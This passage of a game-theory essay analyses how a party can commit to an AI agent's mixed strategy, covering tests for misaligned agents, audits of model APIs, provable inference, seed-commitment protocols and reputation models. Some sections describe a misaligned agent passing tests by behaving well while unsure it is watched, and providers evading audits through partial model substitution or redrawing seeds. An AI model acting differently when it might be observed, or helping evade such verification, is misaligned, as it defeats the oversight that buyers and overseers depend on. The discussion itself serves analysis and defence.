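A high γ helps a misaligned agent pass the tests but makes deployment less valuable to it. Its best choice is γ = *NR*/((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)). With *R* = 1 and a single test (*N* = 1), this is 1/4, so the principal deploys a quarter of misaligned agents. With three tests the principal deploys about 5% of them, and with ten about 0.04%, while aligned agents always pass.

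Chen and colleagues call this screening, and they also find a second effect, disciplining. A misaligned agent that passes the tests still takes the good action with probability γ, because it doesn't know that the tests are over. If the agent values deployment highly enough, the principal may even prefer to deploy it. Disciplining matters more than screening to a buyer, who wants to know how the agent will act in the real negotiation.

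Even if the agent gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real, a principal that commits to a deployment rule can screen almost perfectly by running enough tests. A principal that cannot erase the agent's memory could instead randomize the number of tests, but then the tests help only if the principal can commit to its rule in advance. A buyer that wants to test whether the supplier is committed may therefore need to be able to make commitments too.

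A buyer is also in a weaker position than the principal in this model. It can imitate a real customer, but it doesn't control the supplier's records or the agent's memory. The supplier can also recognise a test even when the agent can't, for instance by checking which account sent it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a provider runs the proper model for requests at temperature 0, which are easy to check, and a worse model for all other requests.

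### Testing whether the interface still serves the same model

An outsider can at least check, without the provider's help, whether an interface still behaves as it did before or as the published weights do. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a standard statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester uses the same prompts to collect one set of completions from the interface and another from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often two completions have the same character or token in the same position. If completions match others from their own set much more often than they match completions from the other set, the two distributions probably differ.

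In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that eleven differed from the weights Meta had released.

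A provider can try to evade such tests by using the substitute model only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried this against the same kind of test. When the original was a small model and the substitute a compressed version of it, the detection rate never reached 20% and was usually close to the test's 5% false-alarm rate. Two honest copies of a model can also look different if they run on different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed with part-time substitution in mind. For each prompt, it ranks one answer from the interface against typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the ranks are evenly spread across prompts. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test cannot reliably detect a model compressed to 8 bits.

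These general tests may also measure the wrong thing for a follower. Compressing a model could change its prose everywhere but leave its probability of D on the same side of one half. A new line in the supplier's prompt could change how the agent bargains without changing how it responds to the encyclopaedia paragraphs that Gao and colleagues used as prompts. A buyer should therefore test with offers like the one it plans to make. But even a perfect test covers only the calls it sampled, and the supplier can change the agent before the next call.

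### Proving which computation produced a reply

The evidence covers the call that matters only if it comes with the reply. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short string that it could not match with any other weights. On its own, the fingerprint shows only that the provider has settled on particular weights. As Lim and Yong point out in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), it does not show whether they are the weights of the model named on the product. To show that those weights produced a given reply, the provider must attach a proof to that reply.

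In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, and can then cover roughly 16 million requests. The proofs reveal nothing about the weights, but they take 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary inference. That overhead is large, though Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

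FlashProve covers only deterministic decoding, such as decoding at temperature 0, so it can verify a pure strategy but not a mixed one. It also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and reasoning models often write more than that before deciding.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does cover random sampling. It proves that a specific set of weights, a specific prompt and a specific seed produced the whole reply. A seed is a number from which software computes all of its "random" choices, so rerunning a program with the same seed gives the same choices. *Sable* also proves that the reply stopped where it should have, which prevents a provider from cutting off an inconvenient ending.

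Other systems save money by proving only part of the computation. Lim and Yong divide it into pieces, have the provider commit to the values that pass between them, and check a few pieces chosen at random. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks random samples, but works with the floating-point arithmetic that providers normally use. The following figures come from different hardware and models, so they give only a rough idea of the costs.

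| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 s | 19 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | All 4,096 tokens of a request | 93 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs (Lim and Yong) | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 pieces | 1,259 s | 4 MiB | 46 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | A random sample of steps | 450 s | 8 MiB | 0.01 s |

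Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is affordable for most negotiations that involve real money. Any one attempt at a false proof has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of succeeding. But Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware. The ordinary and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B agree on the most likely token 86.3% of the time. The whole-number version's sampler never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one, so some rare actions become impossible. A buyer that learned the distribution by sampling the ordinary model would have a proof about a slightly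 different agent, so it should sample the version the supplier will use.

Another difficulty is that Sable's verifier needs to see the entire prompt, including any hidden instructions that a supplier won't want to reveal, such as its lowest acceptable price. FlashProve-Next therefore includes the hidden prompt and the sampling rule in the published fingerprint. The buyer never reads the instructions, but it can sample the agent under that fingerprint and later check that the agent it negotiates with has the same one. This would come close to making Katz's unobservable contract observable, since the buyer could learn the contract's effects without seeing its terms.

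FlashProve-Next's default settings, however, would let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money on computation, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full computation. Those small changes are the main concern in a negotiation, where changing one token in two hundred, well within even the 10% limit, may turn a refusal into an acceptance.

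Checking random pieces has a similar weakness. In Lim and Yong's test on a 70-billion-parameter model, two proofs covered the ends and three covered pieces chosen at random from the 161 in the interior. A single false interior piece therefore had a 1.9% chance of being caught. Catching it with 50% probability would take 37 independent audits, and 95% would take 160. Worse, if the choice of pieces depends only on data the provider supplies, the provider can fabricate a value, see which pieces the audit would pick, and start again if they would expose it. This is like the redraw in the example game, except that the provider redraws the audit instead of the action. On GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

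Some alternatives to proofs require less computation. In *Maverick* (2026), the client checks the server's matrix multiplications as they arrive, and the server does no work beyond ordinary inference. For Llama 4, the client stores only 3.3 GB, while the model's weights take up about 400 GB. Another option is trusted hardware, where the agent runs in a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about the code it is running. Song objects that the buyer must then trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and its resistance to physical snooping, and that the method works only on certain chips. The signed statement also doesn't show how many times the operator ran the code. To rule out redraws, the hardware would have to keep a count that the operator cannot reset.

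### Making the draw honest

Some checks on inference do not constrain the draw at all. Karvonen and colleagues explain why this is true of methods that fingerprint a model's internal activity. A provider can write any text, feed it through the correct model and record the resulting activity. The fingerprints will match perfectly even though the model did not choose the words. A leader could use this method to produce a valid fingerprint for U whenever it wanted.

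Karvonen and colleagues check the draw itself by fixing the seed. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. Someone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives the same token. In their experiments, over 98% of tokens matched, and when one didn't, numerical noise usually left only two or three candidates. Within 300 tokens, the check detected 4-bit compression of the model almost perfectly. A wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens to detect, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 could take several thousand. The provider does no extra work, but the checker needs the weights, and the evidence is stronger for a long record than for one decision.

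Fixing the seed helps only if the leader cannot choose it. Otherwise, the leader can try seeds in private until one gives U, which takes two attempts on average in the example game. The proof for that seed will still be valid. Song lists this among the things FlashProve-Next does not prevent.

In Sable, the client contributes a random number that determines the seed, so the provider cannot choose it. That works well for a customer who wants honest service, but a follower in a leadership game who has the weights and the prompt can run the agent with its own seed and learn the realised action before responding. In the example game, this would cut the leader's payoff to 1.5, just as tossing a coin in plain sight does. The follower could even try different seeds until the agent took the action the follower wanted.

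Neither side should therefore know the seed until the follower has moved. The two of them can arrange this as follows:

1. The leader publishes a fingerprint of its agent, including the prompt and settings, and a fingerprint of a secret random number.
2. The follower makes its move, which it cannot take back, and sends a random number of its own.
3. The leader reveals its secret number, and the follower checks it against the fingerprint.
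4. A fixed formula combines the two numbers into a seed, and the leader runs the agent with that seed and proves the result.

The leader cannot change its number after seeing the follower's, and the follower moves before it can work out the seed. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference spread over many computers, uses a related method to pick which parts of the computation to audit. Every participant first commits to its results, and the system then computes a public seed from all the commitments. The commitments have to be simultaneous or hidden, because otherwise the last participant can try several versions of its own commitment and post the one that gives the seed that suits it best.

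The four steps leave the leader one way to cheat. It learns the result first, so if D comes up it can claim a technical fault and ask to start again. If the follower agrees, the leader gets a redraw. Solberg considers the same problem with a server that refuses requests until it gets a favourable seed, and suggests two defences. The client can count refusals, or it can send its random number only after the server has bound itself to answer. Counting works well if honest failures are rare. Song's target is at most one failure in about a million replies, and at that rate even two refusals in a row would look very suspicious. A leader that redraws once whenever D comes up would refuse half the time.

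The players can also make refusal unprofitable. After the follower has chosen R, the leader earns 2 by going through with D, so it has no reason to refuse if refusing always leaves it with less than 2. A deposit that the leader forfeits by refusing could ensure this. Lim and Yong recommend binding every retry to the original request, so that a failure never produces a new draw.

A public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable random numbers at fixed times, would remove the leader's power to withhold its secret. The players agree in advance to use a particular future number as the seed. If the weights and the prompt are also public, and the agent runs on exact arithmetic like Sable's, the follower can compute the agent's action once the number appears, so the leader would gain nothing by staying silent about a D. The leader must not be able to pick which of the beacon's numbers counts,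 since this would again let it choose among draws.

A trustworthy third party, if one is available, could make the draw. The leader would tell it to play D with probability 0.501, the follower would move, and the third party would then draw the action and carry it out. Nobody would need to prove anything about a language model. Leskelä discusses a more ambitious arbitrator, which would examine AI systems and judge whether they intend to keep their word. It would have to be much more capable than the systems it judged, and might cost more than the resulting cooperation was worth. An arbitrator that only draws random numbers doesn't need that ability, but it must be honest towards both players, because it could redraw for the leader or reveal the result early to the follower.

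### Carrying out the result

A proof that the agent chose D doesn't make the leader play D. The supplier's agent may refuse a low offer and attach a valid proof, but the sales manager may then phone the buyer and accept the offer. If buyers come to expect such calls, they will keep making low offers, and the supplier will lose the benefit of an agent that refuses them.

Leskelä describes automatic mechanisms that address this by leaving nobody with a decision to make. The Soviet Union is believed to have built nuclear control systems that could retaliate with very little human involvement. Companies make investments they cannot reverse, and armies mobilise troops that would be too costly to recall. For the supplier, the equivalent would be a payment system that accepts only deals the agent has approved. Such mechanisms are easy for others to understand, but they handle unforeseen events badly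 and can't represent a complicated agreement. The party that sets one up may also have left itself a way around it.

Reputation is a weaker substitute that needs no special mechanism. A supplier that expects to meet many more buyers has a reason not to override its agent today. Leskelä objects that a strategic agent will keep its promises while the stakes are low and break them when the stakes are high enough. A supplier that redraws U is also unlikely to lose its reputation for honest draws if nobody can tell an honest U from a redrawn one.

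Most of these methods need the follower's cooperation, since it has to send a random number or check a proof. Leskelä infers from this that AI systems will find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because the target of a threat can refuse to look at the evidence. The example game falls between the two. The follower gets about 0.5 if it verifies the leader's half-and-half commitment and 1 if it refuses, so it should visibly refuse before the leader commits, if it can. The leader would then have to offer a better distribution to get it to take part. Always playing D would give the follower only 1, the same as refusing.

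## Commitment when the distribution is seen imperfectly

A leader that has committed itself must still communicate that commitment to the follower. The follower may misread the leader's action, see only a few draws from the leader's distribution, or have only a record of past play. The best-known result on imperfect observation is also the most pessimistic.

### Why a follower might ignore the evidence

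Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the second assumption and found that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's choice eliminates the leader's advantage.

Suppose the leader in the example game makes a final choice between U and D, and the follower then gets a report of "U" or "D" that is wrong with probability *e*. It is not an equilibrium for the leader always to play D and the follower to trust the report, even though both seem to do well. A follower that is certain of D will treat a report of "U" as a mistake and play R after either report, since R is its best response to D. The leader then earns 3 from U and only 2 from D, so it switches to U. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader plays U and the follower plays L after either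 report. Each player earns 1, as if the leader had no power to commit.

This argument works for any *e* above zero, but only if the follower is already very confident of D. By Bayes' rule, a follower that sees "U" should still answer R only if its prior probability of D was above 1 − *e*, which is 99% when the error rate is 1%.

A similar problem arises when a buyer samples a supplier's agent. Suppose the supplier can secretly choose any probability *q* of playing D, and the buyer is certain that it chose 0.6. If a thousand trials all came up U, the buyer would attribute them to very bad luck and still answer R, so the supplier could choose *q* = 0 without losing anything. The same reasoning rules out every *q* strictly between one half and 1, because any such distribution could produce any sample.

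A leader that always plays D escapes this problem, because its sample cannot contain a single U. If the follower answers R only when all *n* draws are D, a leader that plays D with probability *q* earns

2*q*ⁿ + 1 − *q*,

which is never more than the 2 it gets at *q* = 1. The follower's rule makes sense too, since a U shows that the leader isn't doing what the follower expected. So the leader can still earn the 2 that comes from pure commitment. The extra half unit from mixing is what the follower's certainty puts at risk.

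### A mixed equilibrium that keeps most of the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that when the observation error is small, such games always have a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one under perfect observation.

To find it in the example game, let the leader play D with probability 1 − *e*. A report of "U" can arise in two ways: the leader played D and the report was wrong, or the leader played U and the report was right. Each has probability *e*(1 − *e*), so after "U" the follower is indifferent between L and R. After "D" it prefers R.

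Let *b* be the probability that it answers R after "U". The leader earns

2[(1 − *e*) + *eb*] from D, and

1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*] from U.

The leader is willing to mix only if these are equal, which requires

*b* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

At *e* = 0.01, the leader plays D 99% of the time and the follower plays R after about 49% of "U" reports. The leader earns 2 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), or about 1.99, which is only about 0.01 less than it would earn from a perfectly visible commitment to D. The follower earns 0.99.

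Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes every equilibrium of Bagwell's own example, which gives the players the same incentives as the example game. At 99% accuracy, the three equilibria are the pure one, the one above, and one in which the leader plays D only 1% of the time, which would earn it about 1.01 in the example game. The equilibrium with a high probability of D exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time, since below that *b* would have to be negative.

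A similar result holds with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that in generic games at least one equilibrium outcome of the noiseless game is the limit of equilibrium outcomes of the noisy game as the noise goes to zero. Players won't necessarily reach that equilibrium, but van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that selects it. By contrast, almost every evolutionary or learning process that Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag considered led to the outcome without commitment, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*.

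One reason for doubt is that the follower has no incentive to mix in the right proportions. In the example game, it earns 0.99 whether it answers R to 49% of "U" reports, trusts every report, or plays R without looking at the report. The leader's advantage depends on which of these the follower does. If the follower always plays R, the leader will move to U.

### How much uncertainty the follower needs

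Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that Bagwell's result is fragile. They say that when a follower is free to ignore what it sees, a leader can gain from commitment only if the observation is useful to the follower, which it isn't if the follower already knows what the leader will do. But real followers are rarely so sure about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so they have a reason to look, and a leader that expects this has a reason to influence what they see.

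This is convincing as a claim about which followers will actually respond to evidence, but it is slightly too strong as a strict condition, because in the mixed equilibrium above the leader earns 1.99 even though the report has no value to the follower. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also cite a 1999 result by Giovanni Maggi. If the leader has private information that affects its choice, such as its costs, a pure-strategy equilibrium can preserve the leader's advantage, because the follower can no longer deduce the leader's action and so can learn something from the report. A buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs or instructions is in this position.

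Occasional perfect observation can also work better than constant but slightly unreliable observation, because the follower cannot dismiss what it sees as a mistake. Suppose the follower sees the leader's action with probability *s* and otherwise sees nothing. If it sees the action, D earns the leader 1 more than U, because the follower responds with R instead of L. If it sees nothing, U earns 1 more. So D is better for the leader whenever *s* is above one half, even if the follower is certain what the leader will do.

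*Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) tested this kind of observation with people playing competing firms. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their actions, as the theory predicts, but they did not fully use their advantage. Informed followers also tended to produce slightly more than their best response.

### Bagwell's claim in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same best responses as the example game, with cash payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. Each player kept the same role and never met the same opponent twice.

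The leader wrote a choice on a sticker and put it in an envelope. A chip drawn from an urn of 100 chips determined whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower read the report, chose a response, and only then opened the envelope. Forty students played at each of three error rates for five rounds, and another 22 played ten rounds at the highest rate.

| Error rate | Leaders choosing D in the first round | Leaders choosing D in the last round |
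|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With a 10% error rate, inexperienced leaders behaved somewhat as Bagwell's result suggests. With practice they moved towards D, and with a 1% error rate nearly all of them chose it. The group without noise chose D less often by the end. Huck and Müller attribute this partly to boredom, because those players understood the game by the second round and some began to vary their choices for the sake of it.

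The followers' behaviour explains why leaders learned to play D. In the sessions with noise, followers who saw a report of "D" answered L in only 16 of 212 cases. When followers trust the report, the leader's expected payoff is 2(1 − *e*) from D and 1 + 2*e* from U, so D is better whenever the error rate *e* is below 25%.

It is less clear whether the students were playing the mixed equilibrium. In the last round, the leaders' choices were statistically compatible with it, but reports of "U" were rare, so there was little evidence on how followers responded to them. Over the five rounds at 1%, followers answered R to 4 of 18 such reports, or about 22%, whereas the equilibrium requires 49%. They seem to have usually believed the reports rather than randomised to keep the leader indifferent. This helps the leader, because a trusting follower gives it more reason to play D.

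### When the follower has to pay to look

Felix Várdy found in 2004 that a small cost of observing the leader's action has much the same effect as a small error in observing it. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows the leader's action and so never chooses to observe it, which leaves the leader with no reason to commit.

A mixed equilibrium again restores the advantage. In the example game, suppose that seeing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff by *c*, with *c* below one half. The leader plays D with probability 1 − *c*, and U just often enough to make looking worthwhile. The follower looks half the time and plays R whenever it doesn't look. It earns 1 − *c* whether or not it looks. The leader earns 2 from D, and from U it earns 1 if the follower looks and 3 if it doesn't, which also averages 2. The leader therefore keeps the full payoff of a pure commitment.

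Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies players who spend effort to win a prize, such as companies that lobby for a licence. Effort can take any value, and the leader always has a single best level, so it chooses that level instead of mixing. The follower predicts the level and never pays to observe it. As a result, any cost of observation, however small, eliminates the value of commitment in every equilibrium.

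The outcome changes if the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. Morgan and Várdy give the example of a long jumper who sees how far a rival has jumped. Luck also affects the distance, so even a follower that knows exactly how hard the leader tried can learn something by looking. If the cost is small enough, the follower looks, and the leader keeps its full advantage.

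Mistakes can also restore the advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the negative result to many standard models of competition between firms, but finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational. One model of such players is quantal-response equilibrium, in which they sometimes choose inferior actions, but less often when the loss is larger. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report supporting evidence from a 2004 laboratory study by Morgan and Várdy, in which leaders kept their advantage when the cost of observation was low and lost it when the cost was high.

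### Learning a binding distribution from a sample

Now suppose the leader is bound to its distribution and the follower is willing to learn from what it sees. The follower watches *n* independent draws, then plays R if more than half are D and L otherwise. This rule is sensible if the follower initially has no idea whether the leader favours U or D.

Playing D with probability just above one half is no longer the leader's best commitment. With *q* = 0.51, the leader would earn 2.49 from a follower that knew the distribution exactly. But a follower that runs a thousand trials has about a 27% chance of seeing D in no more than half of them. Each wrong answer lowers the leader's payoff by 2, so its expected payoff is about 1.94, less than it would get by always playing D. With *q* = 0.5 and an odd number of draws, the follower answers L half the time and the leader earns 1.5, no matter how large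 the sample is.

The leader should therefore add a safety margin *m* and play D with probability 1/2 + *m*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its true value, limits the probability of a wrong answer to

exp(−2*nm*²).

The leader earns 2.5 − *m* when the follower answers R and 2 less when it answers L. Its expected payoff is therefore at least

2.5 − *m* − 2 exp(−2*nm*²).

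A wider margin gives the follower more every time but makes mistakes rarer. The guarantee is highest where these two effects balance, at the *m* that solves 8*nm* exp(−2*nm*²) = 1.

| Draws seen by the follower | Best margin | Probability of D | Leader's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.655 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.555 | 2.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.519 | 2.48 |

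Taking ten times as many draws shrinks the gap between the guaranteed payoff and 2.5 by a factor of slightly less than three. With only ten draws, the guaranteed payoff is barely better than the 2 from always playing D. But Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For 100 draws, a normal approximation gives a best margin of about 0.12 and a payoff of about 2.36.

Poor observation helps the follower here. Its payoff is close to the probability of D, so it earns about 0.92 when it can see ten draws and 0.52 with ten thousand. Similarly, a supplier offers better terms to a buyer who is known to test very little.

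The leader also needs to know roughly how many draws the follower will see. If it chooses *q* = 0.555 expecting a follower with 1,000 draws and meets one with only ten, it earns about 1.5. It loses much less from the opposite mistake, since a leader that chooses *q* = 0.655 and meets a follower with 1,000 draws still earns about 2.35. A supplier that deals with both careful and careless buyers should therefore favour the wider margin.

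### Commitments that survive sampling error

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) extends this analysis to other games. In its model, the follower estimates the leader's distribution from *N* past actions and best-responds to the estimate. Bagwell's problem doesn't arise because the follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs, so it can't work out which distribution the leader would have chosen and must rely on the sample.

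Their first theorem covers games in which the leader has two actions, its optimal commitment is mixed, and its payoff jumps at that commitment because the follower switches response there. Once the sample is large enough, a leader that uses this textbook optimum earns strictly less than its ideal payoff, and the gap does not close as the sample grows. The follower's estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the switching point, so the probability of a wrong response stays near one half. In one example, the leader's ideal payoff is 1/2 but its expected payoff is 0 for any finite sample.

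Misperception can occasionally help the leader. In another example, the follower has a third response that is very good for the leader, but it chooses this response only if it greatly overestimates one of the leader's probabilities. With very few observations, the chance of this error can make up for the errors that hurt the leader. From eight observations on, the leader gets no more than its ideal payoff of 1/2, and its payoff approaches 1/4 as the number of observations grows. This happens because the helpful error requires a large misjudgement and so becomes exponentially rare, while even a tiny misjudgement can cause a harmful one.

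The remedy generalizes the safety margin. The leader starts from the optimal commitment and moves slightly into the region of distributions where the response the leader wants is strictly best for the follower. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the loss then shrinks almost as fast as √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is roughly the number of actions over which the leader mixes. The bound requires at least on the order of *k* observations, and its constants depend on the region's shape. If the optimum is at a narrow corner, moving away from one border can bring the leader close to another.

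Muthukumar and Sahai show that a leader can gain only a little by choosing a distribution that followers tend to misread. No distribution can beat the ideal payoff by more than a constant times *r*√(*k*/*N*), where *r* is the number of responses available to the follower, so a supplier that expects thorough testing has little to gain from trying to confuse the buyer. Finding the best distribution for a finite sample is also NP-hard.

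They also simulated random security games with five targets. The textbook optimum did badly on average, because it usually lay on the border where the observer would switch to another response. The adjusted commitments did much better, and their shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√*N*.

The leader doesn't need to adjust its commitment in two kinds of game. When the optimal commitment is pure, every sample from it is the same, so the follower always responds as expected. In a zero-sum game, the follower's correct response is the worst for the leader, so a mistake by the follower can only help the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai give a zero-sum game in which the leader's ideal payoff is 1/2, but it earns 3/4 against a follower that has seen only one action.

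### Building a reputation for a mixed strategy

The analysis of samples has so far assumed that something binds the leader to its strategy. Often nothing does, and the follower has only the leader's record to judge by. The leader can then play U at any time, though it may lose future business if it does.

Economists model this with commitment types, which *Maintaining a Reputation against a Patient Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) describes as players locked into a particular strategy. The leader knows whether it is a commitment type or a normal player, who can choose any strategy. Followers don't know, but assign some probability to each. A normal leader can then gain by imitating a commitment type. Most of these models assume that each follower cares only about the current round, as a buyer who makes a single purchase would.

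In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied this problem when followers cannot see the leader's strategy directly. Even with perfect records, followers observe a mixed strategy imperfectly, because each round reveals only one action. Fudenberg and Levine proved that for generic payoffs, as the leader becomes more patient, its equilibrium payoff approaches the most it could earn by publicly committing to any strategy, including a mixed one. So in the example game, a patient enough leader can get close to 2.5.

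To see why, suppose followers give a probability μ to the possibility that the leader is a machine that plays D 60% of the time. A normal leader imitates it exactly. A follower answers L only when it expects D at most half the time. In any such round the leader is playing D more often than the follower expects, so on average the outcome makes the machine look more likely. This cannot go on for long before followers are convinced. If the machine plays D with probability *q*, the expected number of rounds in which followers answer L is at most

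ln(1/μ) / [*q* ln(2*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln(2(1 − *q*))].

The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy between the machine's distribution and an even mixture. It measures how much evidence each round provides on average. For a machine that always plays D, the second term is zero.

| Probability of D that the leader imitates | Leader's payoff once believed | Maximum expected L answers if μ = 1% | Maximum expected L answers if μ = 50% |
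|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 229 | 34 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 23,000 | 3,500 |

A leader can quickly build a reputation for always playing D, but a reputation for playing D 51% of the time may take thousands of rounds, because followers need that many to tell 51% from 50%. The leader loses 2 each time a follower answers L, so if μ is 1%, a leader that imitates the 60% machine might need more than a thousand rounds before it was better off than with a reputation for pure D. Mixing is therefore more profitable only for a leader that expects to play for a very long time.

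For human players, the machine is mainly a theoretical device, and it is hard to choose a value for μ. An AI agent with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no one who overrides it really is a commitment type. Buyers who know that many suppliers don't override their agents may reasonably start with a μ far above 1%. Even a supplier that does override its agent can then build its reputation faster.

The theorem applies only if the record statistically identifies the leader's strategy, meaning that different strategies produce different patterns of outcomes. This condition can easily fail in a marketplace. If a site publishes only completed sales, an agent that refuses 70% of low offers may leave the same kind of record as one that refuses 10%, and then it can't build a reputation for refusing, however patient it is.

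### Why such reputations fade

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) showed that if followers monitor the leader imperfectly, the leader cannot permanently keep a reputation for a strategy that would not be an equilibrium strategy if everyone knew its type. In the example game, everyone would expect UL if they knew the leader's type, so a reputation for playing D 60% of the time must eventually fade.

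The reason is that a strong reputation is hard to damage, so the leader is tempted to exploit it. Suppose followers are 99.9% sure they face the 60% machine, and believe that a normal leader would always play U. The machine plays U 40% of the time, so a single U lowers their confidence only to about 99.75%. The leader gains 1 by playing U instead of D and loses almost none of its reputation. Followers would switch to L only after six U's in a row.

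Followers can foresee this. Once they are nearly certain that the leader is a machine, no single lapse would hurt a normal leader, so it has an incentive to play U more often than the machine would. Its record then gradually diverges from the machine's, and followers learn that it is not a machine. The reputation could last only if a normal leader kept imitating the machine despite this incentive.

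This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result. Their leader values early rounds more than late ones, so it can average close to 2.5 over the rounds that matter most to it and still lose its reputation in the end. A real machine doesn't lose its reputation this way, because its long-run record matches what followers expect.

A leader with a reputation for always playing D cannot exploit it in this way if followers see every action correctly, because a single U would show that the reputation is false. Observation errors make the exploitation possible, because the leader can blame a reported U on a mistake.

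### When many copies share one record

A human negotiator builds a record one deal at a time, but an AI agent may have thousands of copies working at once. Experience with one copy carries over to the others, so together they could complete the 229 rounds needed for the 60% reputation in an afternoon. Pedestrians already learn this way when they judge a self-driving car by how often others with the same software have stopped for them.

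Copies add to the sample only if they share a distribution and draw from it independently. A thousand copies that use the same prompt and random seed provide only one draw. If operators have given the copies different instructions, the record reflects a mixture of distributions that may not match any single copy's.

Large shared records make big deviations much harder to hide. Suppose one company controls a thousand copies of an agent, each making one deal a day, and their record is published every night. The copies have a reputation for playing D 60% of the time. If the company switches all of them to U for a day, it gains 0.6 per deal, or 600 in total. That night, followers see a thousand U's and stop answering R. From then on the company earns 1 per deal instead of 2.4, so it loses 1,400 a day. A single agent that plays U for one day faces the same gain and loss per deal, but it keeps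 its reputation because one U is consistent with playing D 60% of the time.

They are less effective against small ones. If the company lowers the probability of D from 60% to 59%, it gains 0.01 per deal, or ten units a day. The standard error of one day's record is about 1.5 percentage points, so followers would need about ten days of records for the change to reach two standard errors. The process that Cripps and colleagues describe would still operate, but the company would have to exploit its reputation in smaller steps.

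Sharing a record is riskier when the copies belong to different companies. Suppose 100 suppliers use the same model, which plays D 60% of the time, and buyers see only the combined record. A supplier that secretly changes its agent to always play U earns 3 per deal instead of 2.4, while the combined rate of D falls by only 0.6 percentage points. If 16 suppliers do this, the rate is still 50.4% and buyers don't react. If one more joins them, the rate drops to 49.8% and buyers switch to L. The honest suppliers then earn 0.4 per deal, and those that always play U earn 1.

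Each supplier gets the whole benefit of its own deviation but bears only a small part of the damage to the shared reputation, as with overfishing. Records that identify the supplier would solve this, but each supplier's record would be shorter than the shared one, and each would need to build its own reputation. The model's provider could instead enforce a common policy on all the agents. It would have a strong reason to protect the shared reputation if its income depended on the suppliers' profits, and a much weaker one if it charged by the token.

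Updates to the model make its old record less reliable and leave followers less certain what kind of leader they face. That hurts a supplier whose agent had a good reputation. But reputations fade because followers eventually learn the leader's type, so occasional updates that renew their doubt could also give a normal leader a lasting reason to keep imitating the machine.

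## When the counterpart must pay to learn the distribution

A follower with no record to study can sometimes pay for the information. A buyer might pay for a few hundred trial negotiations with a supplier's agent, or pay an engineer to read the agent's code. Even a small price changes the game, because the buyer will pay only for information that could change its decision, and the supplier can anticipate this.

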